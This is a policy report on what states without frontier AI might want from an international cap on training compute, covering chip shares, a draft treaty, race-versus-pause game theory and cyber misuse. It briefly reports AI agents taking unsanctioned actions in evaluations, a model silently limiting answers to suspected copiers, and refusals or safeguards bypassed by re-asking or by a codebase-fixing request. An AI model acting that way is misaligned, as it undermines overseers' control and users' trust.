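# What states without frontier AI want from a cap on AI training

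## Non-frontier states and how a training cap would work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit a huge body of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training cap would be an internationally agreed limit on the training compute of any training run, anywhere in the world.

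No cap on AI training exists. Advocates want one to prevent anyone from building AI systems with certain dangerous abilities. They mostly address the United States and China, where developers train nearly all frontier models. Every other state would also be subject to the cap, and would have a stake in what it prevents, how long it lasts and who enforces it.

### Who can train a frontier model

Chips are the main obstacle to training a frontier model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) measure computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as the unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on fairly optimistic assumptions, perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, ten thousand times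 more, which would take the same sixteen chips 200 years. Finishing in about a hundred days would take some 12,000 chips, which would cost $375 million at that price, before paying for buildings, electricity, staff and the experiments that precede the final run. People are scarce too. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical to frontier work.

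The usual figures for shares of the world's computing capacity are 75 percent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the European Union. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, gave them without a source in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, September 2026). The first two match an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI. It estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States contained about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance (the combined speed of large groups of AI chips) and China 15 percent. The EU figure is less well supported. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives "< 5%" and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, but Epoch AI's own statement of the shares has no EU figure and only describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

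Those shares are also more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, gives a newer estimate based on customs records for chips delivered since 2022. It puts 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the rest of the world, with 18 percent, might hold very roughly three million, compared with the 12,000 needed in the calculation above. But those chips are scattered over many countries and may belong to companies based elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*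 estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. The largest project outside the United States on Epoch AI's list of clusters is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 will build and then operate with several American companies.

The gap looks wider when measured by models instead of chips. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal attributes forty notable models in 2024 to the United States, fifteen to China and three to Europe. Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all training compute at the frontier.

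### Non-frontier states and middle powers

A non-frontier state is one in which no developer trains frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published third-party estimates, no developer headquartered there had by 30 July 2026 trained a general-purpose model with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Senate Bill 53. Almost every state in the world counts as non-frontier by this test.

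"Middle power" is a narrower term, and international relations scholars have never agreed on a definition. Earlier writing on AI mostly reserved it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth condition because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, whose governments are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. They instead count a state as a middle power if its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how developers deploy their models and what they must demonstrate. In this report, a middle power is a non-frontier state or bloc with enough market, regional, industrial or diplomatic weight to influence how AI is built or used elsewhere. Taiwan qualifies on industry alone because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip.

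France and Canada are near the boundary. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below the line. France could cross it soon. Epoch AI's list includes a French campus planned for 2028, with Mistral as a user. The first phase of the campus would hold close to 500,000 chips, about forty times the number in the sum above. Crossing the line would not by itself put France at the frontier, because the 10²⁶ figure is fixed while the leaders' models keep improving.

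Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier developers, has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent. Schwab and colleagues count Britain as a middle power, which fits their test only if the developer is taken to be Google, with its headquarters in the United States. That reading seems right for a rule about training compute, since an American company decides whether to start a large run and has most of the chips for it. It works less well for a rule about research, because British law applies to DeepMind's London staff, and Britain would have a lot to enforce if a treaty restricted what AI researchers may work on.

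### A cap in practice

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed draft of such a treaty. The institute has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence. They offer the text as an illustration and concede that the political will for it does not exist. Its core is a set of compute thresholds, and they call its numbers "our best guess".

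| Training compute | Rule in the draft of Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The last row is there because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run them. A treaty cannot recall these models, but it can forbid large modifications to them. A technical body may authorise exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

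The treaty would affect non-frontier states most directly through its middle band. Suppose a university consortium in a member state wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. Its government must first report the run to the technical body and provide all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The consortium may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can halt the run if the model starts to show worrying abilities.

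Inspectors can enforce the cap only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters. They must also update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to ship their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The limit is sixteen because, at the speed given earlier, sixteen chips pass the monitoring line in a week but need two years to reach the cap, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for evading it.

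Monitoring then extends to new chips, from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales to states outside the treaty face a presumption of denial, which gives governments a reason to join.

Running a finished model for users, called inference, would stay legal, so inspectors must be able to distinguish it from training above the cap. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so an operator whose chips are linked by slow cables can serve customers but cannot train a large model. Inspectors would combine limits on connection speed with cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared workloads. If they still could not tell how chips were being used, the chips would have to be switched off. Monitoring devices inside the chips could eventually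 replace inspectors on site, but Scher and colleagues expect ideal versions to take two to five years to develop.

The draft treaty also restricts research, which the authors call regrettable but necessary. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave a 7.2-fold saving. If this trend continued under a cap, smaller and smaller clusters would become dangerous, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread over scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers,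 and auditors from the two countries would work inside high-risk organisations.

The draft relies on intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to detect secret projects. Members must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A host state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and no country can receive more than twenty a year. Each one needs the consent of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The council must also agree to lasting changes in the thresholds and to every transfer of chip-making equipment. It can admit other states but is not required to.

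The 120-day inventory looks like the step in the plan most likely to fail, even though a treaty that both governments wanted to keep would allow far better access than export officials have now. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. That range is too wide for anyone to claim to know where the chips went.

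### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Although advocates of a cap fear what AI models could do, a cap limits the compute used to train them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They settle for limiting compute because it can be estimated in advance and checked afterwards.

A cap on training would only loosely limit what AI models can do. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers selected and cleaned their data carefully. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a training cap would not restrict.

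A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Suppose that some dangerous ability needs a run of size *C* with today's methods, and that the requirement falls threefold a year. After *t* years a developer needs only *C*/3ᵗ. A cap at a hundredth of *C* would then prevent that ability for a little over four years (3 to the power 4.2 is about 100), or longer if a ban on research slows the fall. In August 2025 the draft set its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because that was slightly below the 3×10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art. Fourteen months later, if the historical threefold rate has held, 10²⁴ FLOP achieves about what 3.6×10²⁴ did then, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. A treaty signed now with the same aim would need a lower cap.

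The right level for a cap depends on the capability it is meant to prevent. It has to lie below the smallest training run that could produce that capability, with a margin for better methods, and nobody knows how large that run would be for any capability. Legislators have set compute thresholds for other purposes at different levels. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and California's threshold is ten times higher. Both thresholds trigger duties for developers but do not prohibit training.

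### Three targets

One possible target for a cap is misuse, meaning deliberate harm that people do with the help of an AI system. The standard examples are large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive such catastrophes, and treat preventing them as a side benefit of a halt. Part of the danger may come from existing models whose weights anyone can download. A cap can keep this danger from growing but cannot remove it, so a government worried mainly about criminals would also want rules on how companies release models and who may use them.

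Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them, and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Those agents did not permanently escape human control, and it is disputed whether more capable ones could. A cap meant to prevent loss of control would aim to stop training before AI systems can resist correction, or before they can automate AI research and improve their successors faster than people can check them. Scher and colleagues set their limit with automated AI research in mind.

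Another concern is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. The draft treaty defines it more narrowly, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which makes it an extreme case of lost control. But a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would also be dangerous to everyone else. Its owners might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on every other state. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, could leave perhaps one to ten individuals in charge of the most powerful technology in existence. Segal, who does not take superintelligence for granted, adds that if AI systems start improving themselves rapidly, the middle powers "will never be able to catch up".

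For a state that will never train at the limit, the level of the cap matters less than the conditions for lifting it, which depend on what the cap is meant to prevent. A cap against misuse could rise once defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases were good enough. A cap against loss of control could rise once researchers had shown that they can control very capable systems. Scher and colleagues base their conditions for relaxing the cap mainly on such control, including a track record of solving alignment problems over several years, and add that world leaders "may also wish to stipulate" limits on the concentration of power. Those limits matter to a government that mainly fears a superintelligence in foreign hands, because if proof of control is enough to lift the cap, it will be lifted just when Washington or Beijing has learned how to build a superintelligence that obeys.

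## How the choice looks to a state that cannot win the race

Whether a government without frontier models should want a cap depends on what it expects to happen without one. Most formal work on this question leaves such governments out. It models a contest between two states that could each build superintelligence, usually the United States and China, to determine whether either would ever choose to stop.

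*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns a value to every outcome of that contest, which makes it possible to add a third state. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The paper's conclusion that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest supports the institute's position, but the algebra is short and anyone can check it.

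### Two states that race or pause

Each state chooses once, to race or to pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. *C* measures how bad that catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win, so *C* = 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

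A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it still wins, it wins safely. A state that races has an 85 percent chance of keeping control of what it builds. Call the state with the lead the front-runner, and let *P* be its chance of winning when both states choose alike. If both race, the front-runner can expect

0.85 × [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *W*)] − 0.15*C*

*P* depends on the size of the lead and on σ, which sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. Racing also adds speed. With σ at 0.1, a front-runner whose *P* is 70 percent would have a 34 percent chance of winning if it paused while its rival raced, and a 91 percent chance if it raced while its rival paused.

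Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds", which differ in which choices are stable, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. In safe harmony, the catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause. In preemption, the only stable outcome is a race, even if both governments know that it may end in ruin. In trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, because each state would pause if it were sure the other would, and would race if it were not. In subversion, the front-runner pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it has no other way to catch up.

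Their formulas give the following boundaries for a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with σ at 0.1.

| Front-runner's chance when both choose alike | Preemption | Middle world | Safe harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 70% | *C* below 2.6 | Trust, 2.6 to 4.9 | *C* above 4.9 |
| 90% | *C* below 1.0 | Subversion, 1.0 to 3.7 | *C* above 3.7 |

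Mistrust alone can keep evenly matched states stuck in a race over a very wide range of *C*. Subversion appears only when the front-runner's chance of winning exceeds about 79 percent.

A higher *C* moves states out of preemption, and so does a smaller prize. If *W* is 0.7 and the front-runner's chance is 70 percent, trust begins at 1.5 and safe harmony at 3.1. A larger σ has the same effect. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the two boundaries for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves the odds less. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. It makes more sense as luck, because the two chances of winning in their equations always add up to one, which means somebody always builds superintelligence.

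Governments act on the *C* they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks. These are signs of worry, but they don't show how a government weighs that worry against the prize, and the boundaries above depend only on that ratio.

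One intermediate line of the published derivation contains an algebraic error, but the final thresholds do follow from the payoffs. More importantly, the two-state game assumes that when both states pause, the risk falls to zero and one of them still wins, so "pause" means slow and perfectly safe development. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would prevent everyone from building superintelligence while it was in force, and the game has no payoff for that outcome.

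### Adding a state that cannot win

The following extension is this reference's own illustration, not a result of Roussel and colleagues. Its numbers are meant to show how the considerations trade off, not to estimate what any real government believes.

Suppose that a third state has no chance of building superintelligence. If the other two race, it either loses safely or suffers the catastrophe, so it can expect

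0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*

The front-runner's chance *P* has dropped out, since a bystander that expects the same treatment from either winner does not care who wins. If a cap holds, the bystander gets *q*, the value to it of a world without superintelligence. It then prefers the cap whenever

*C* > [0.85(1 − *W*) − *q*] / 0.15

The choice of *q* matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a starting point. In its simple version, a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth zero, and losing to a rival is exactly as bad as winning is good. On a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1, a world without superintelligence is therefore worth 0.5.

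With *q* = 0.5 and a small winner's advantage of 0.2, the bystander expects 0.68 − 0.15*C* from the race, so it prefers a cap once *C* exceeds 1.2. A front-runner with a 70 percent chance of winning expects 0.80 − 0.15*C* and prefers a cap only once *C* exceeds about 2. The table gives the results for other values of *W* and for a bystander that values the capped world at only 0.4.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Bystander, *q* = 0.5 | Bystander, *q* = 0.4 | Front-runner, *q* = 0.5 |
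| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *C* above 2.3 | *C* above 3.0 | *C* above 2.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* above 1.2 | *C* above 1.9 | *C* above 2.0 |
| 0.4 | *C* above 0.1 | *C* above 0.7 | *C* above 1.7 |
| 1 | any *C* | any *C* | *C* above 0.63 |

A government that expects plenty of spillovers from whoever wins, such as new medicines and cheap software, has a weak case for a cap. It would give up most of the benefits of superintelligence to avoid a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which is worthwhile only if it considers the catastrophe very bad. The case is strong for a government that fears subordination. Once *W* passes about 0.41, a bystander with *q* = 0.5 prefers the cap even if it assigns zero harm to lost control, because a race that ends safely still leaves it worse off than having no superintelligence.

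The front-runner's threshold also falls as *W* rises, since it too might lose, but it falls more slowly. The gap between the two thresholds is 0.85*PW*/0.15, so it grows with the prize and with the front-runner's confidence. At *W* = 1, a front-runner that rated its chance at 90 percent would want a cap only if *C* were above 1.8, while the bystander would want one at any *C*. So would a laggard with a 30 percent chance, if it trusted the cap to bind its rival, though it would be more tempted to cheat than the front-runner.

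*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this divergence with an American government that believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it is about to build. It also believes that if it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers no better than losing control. It builds, because building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20 percent chance. Now suppose that a third country fears domination by either power as much as it fears lost control. On the same estimates, it is certain to face the worst outcome if America builds and has a 20 percent chance of facing it if America waits, so it has strong reason to want America to wait.

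A cap could also lower *q* by leaving the bystander worse off than it is today, for instance if the treaty shut it out of the industry for good. At *q* = 0.4 and *W* = 0.2, the bystander's threshold rises from 1.2 to about 1.9, nearly level with the front-runner's. If *q* fell below about 0.38 while the front-runner's stayed at 0.5, the bystander would be harder to persuade than the front-runner. A small winner's prize makes non-frontier states easier to persuade, but the terms of a treaty can cancel most of that advantage.

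The "pause" in the original game resembles a cap that inspectors lift once researchers have shown that they can control superintelligence. If a rival then wins safely, a bystander gets 1 − *W*. That is always better than an unrestrained race, which gives the bystander only 85 percent of that payoff and a share of the risk. If *q* is 0.5, it is better than a lasting cap only when *W* is below 0.5. A state that expects generous spillovers would want the cap lifted as soon as control was reliable, while a state that fears subordination would want it to stay. Both might vote for the same treaty and then disagree about its terms for relaxing the cap.

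### Where the 15 percent comes from

Everything above assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues justify the figure in a footnote with three pieces of survey evidence. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. In an older survey, respondents gave a combined 31 percent to "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Roussel and colleagues do not show how they get from these figures to 15 percent.

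The evidence for the figure is weaker than the footnote suggests. Roussel and colleagues treat 5 percent as the forecast for extinction and argue that the chance of permanent loss of control must be well above it. But AI Impacts, which ran the large survey, asked about extinction and comparably severe outcomes together. Its *FAQ* on methods gives the 2023 median as 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. The 5 percent median and the share of researchers who answered 10 percent or more therefore describe the same answers. The researchers were also forecasting the future of AI as a whole, whereas the figure in the game should be the extra risk from racing compared with a pause, which the game treats as perfectly safe.

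Newer survey answers are closer to 15 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, summarises the survey round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. On the general question, the median chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Only about 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less in the venues it drew on. Fifteen percent lies between the median and the mean, so it is a reasonable illustrative number, though it rests on guesses about something that has never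 happened.

Forecasts also vary with what counts as a disaster. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert forecast of 62 percent by the same year, but for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A government could quote either figure in a debate about a cap, but only the catastrophe killing ten million or more is anything like *C*.

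The bystander's threshold is very sensitive to the choice. These are the values for *W* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Bystander prefers a cap if | Front-runner (70%) prefers a cap if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | *C* above 5.2 | *C* above 7.9 |
| 10% | *C* above 2.2 | *C* above 3.5 |
| 15% | *C* above 1.2 | *C* above 2.0 |
| 25% | *C* above 0.4 | *C* above 0.8 |

How high these bars are depends on what *C* stands for. If it means extinction, most people would probably put it far above 5, and the exact risk would hardly matter. The LessWrong post makes the same argument about the racers. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to make a mutual halt stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. For a disaster that humanity survives and recovers from, *C* could be near 1, and a bystander that expected spillovers could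 then reasonably oppose a cap when the risk is 15 percent.

Katzke and Futerman give a reason to think that the risk depends on *W*. They argue that a superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military lead only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and fast growth leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If they are right, governments that expect a large winner's advantage should also expect a higher risk, and governments that expect slow diffusion should expect a lower one. A bystander with *W* = 0.2 might then belong in the 5 percent row, where it needs *C* above 5.2. This correlation widens the disagreement among non-frontier states, because those already inclined to want a cap gain a second reason for it, while those that doubted it lose much of the reason they had.

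### Unequal harm, bargaining and caps that fail

Roussel and colleagues assume that lost control harms every state equally. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the same assumption in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report with a similar two-country game, and list it as a limitation because some countries may be able to push the risk onto others. The assumption holds for extinction. For lesser harms, a bystander that would suffer twice the harm needs a *C* of only 0.6 in the central case, and one that would suffer half the harm needs 2.4.

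The cost *C* also leaves out war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race could lead states to automate nuclear decisions and could raise tension over Taiwan and its chip factories. (Dung is also an author of the Roussel paper, so the two papers are not independent.) Countries outside the race could suffer from such a war even if nobody built a superintelligence. If racing added a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as lost control, bringing the total risk to 20 percent, the bystander's threshold would drop from 1.2 to 0.7. Enforcing a cap could also cause conflict, which would raise the threshold.

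The players in these games cannot make each other offers, but governments certainly would. Take a bystander with *q* = 0.4, *W* = 0.2 and *C* = 1.5. The race is worth 0.455 to it and the cap 0.4, so the cap's supporters could win it over with a benefit worth a little over 0.055, perhaps guaranteed access to permitted AI systems. A front-runner that wanted to keep racing could promise to share its winnings, but that promise would be much harder to rely on. Abraham and colleagues point out that threats of later punishment can sustain cooperation when players meet repeatedly, but that their game ends once the technology is built. Nobody could force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its promise, whereas states under a cap would continue to need each other.

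The remaining assumption is that a cap works. It could fail because only one side obeys it. In the Roussel game, if the 70 percent front-runner pauses and the laggard races, the laggard wins about two times in three, and the risk to everyone falls from 15 to about 10 percent. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that a single accelerating country exposes the world to the full risk, so a treaty with one serious hold-out makes a bystander no safer.

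Both sides may sign a treaty that later collapses. If collapse only restarts the race that would have happened anyway, the bystander's threshold stays the same whatever the odds of collapse, because it has lost nothing by trying. A collapse into secret projects can raise the threshold, since these may be more careless than open ones. Suppose a broken cap leads to a secret race with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, twice the usual figure. With *W* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, a one-in-five chance of such a race raises the bystander's threshold from 1.2 to about 1.9. If the chance is one in two, no value of *C* makes the cap worthwhile, because the overall risk is 15 percent, the same as without a cap, and the bystander has given up the spillovers. If *W* is 1, however, the bystander prefers the treaty even at those odds, since a safe loss is worth nothing to it and the cap offers a one-in-two chance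 of a payoff of 0.5.

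## Misuse: danger from abroad and dependence on foreign defences

The catastrophe in those calculations was a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, but much less capable AI can do harm through misuse. Frontier models can already find and exploit software flaws, and a criminal who gets hold of one can attack a hospital in a country that had no part in training the model and no say over who uses it.

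### How a dangerous ability crosses a border

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and attributed its skill at finding security flaws to a general ability to understand and modify complex software. Any developer that trains a model to program well enough should therefore expect it to be capable at hacking too, even though developers rarely set out to build a hacking tool.

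Outsiders can use the ability most easily when the developer sells access over the internet. The developer keeps some control, since it can monitor customers, refuse certain requests and close accounts. But the developer and its government decide whom to refuse, and the country where the victims live usually has no part in that decision.

Outsiders can also steal a model's parameters or imitate the model by training another on its answers. OpenAI has strengthened the encryption of saved copies of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had to apologise in June after users learned that its Fable 5 model silently limited its answers to people suspected of copying it, as Matthew Ferren recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

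Finally, a developer may publish a model's parameters. Anyone can then strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The harm depends partly on local defences. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns that frontier models shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The traditional cycle of finding and fixing flaws no longer keeps up, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* by CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. A country with few security staff will probably install fixes more slowly than one with many. It can outlaw AI-assisted attacks, but this does little to stop attackers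 abroad whom it cannot arrest.

### How strong the ability is, and how fast it spreads

By the end of 2025, AISI had tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years of experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of tasks models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then produced some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

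These simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended target. That should reassure a large bank more than a small ministry whose network resembles the simulation. But even strong defences may not be enough. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, quotes the head of America's National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti gives no details of the test, so it is hard to judge how much it shows.

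Criminals cannot yet download anything as capable as Mythos. AISI has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading models. On 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

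The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

Britain's AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 so quickly. In August AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that it helped with offensive work without refusing.

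The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. AISI's trends report found that models exceed its baseline for human experts by up to 60 percent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, but answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the series, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

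Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI as easily as a moderate drawback. It also tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with 2026 models. Anthropic restricts the biological abilities of its strongest models because it thinks people could use them to make dangerous weapons. A government can reasonably treat AI-assisted cyberattacks as a present problem and the threat of AI-assisted biological attacks as still uncertain.

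### Who could use Mythos, Fable and Astra

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, these were twelve American technology companies and about forty other organisations. Britain's AISI tested the model before its release. Of eight European national cybersecurity agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said that whether such tools would reach the open market was an urgent question.

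Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after lobbying by the EU. The two sides then argued over terms. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that one dispute was over how far the company could see into European systems while ENISA used the model. In early June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI*, relaying the Financial Times, names fourteen of the countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, France and Canada. None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though the list may be incomplete. The organisations named in the article are mostly companies, such as Samsung and Swift, so a country could be on the list while its government had no access.

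Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the same month. It is essentially the same model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to withhold both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

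Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not specify the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said that the demonstration had found only minor flaws and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. An official confirmed to Bloomberg only that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

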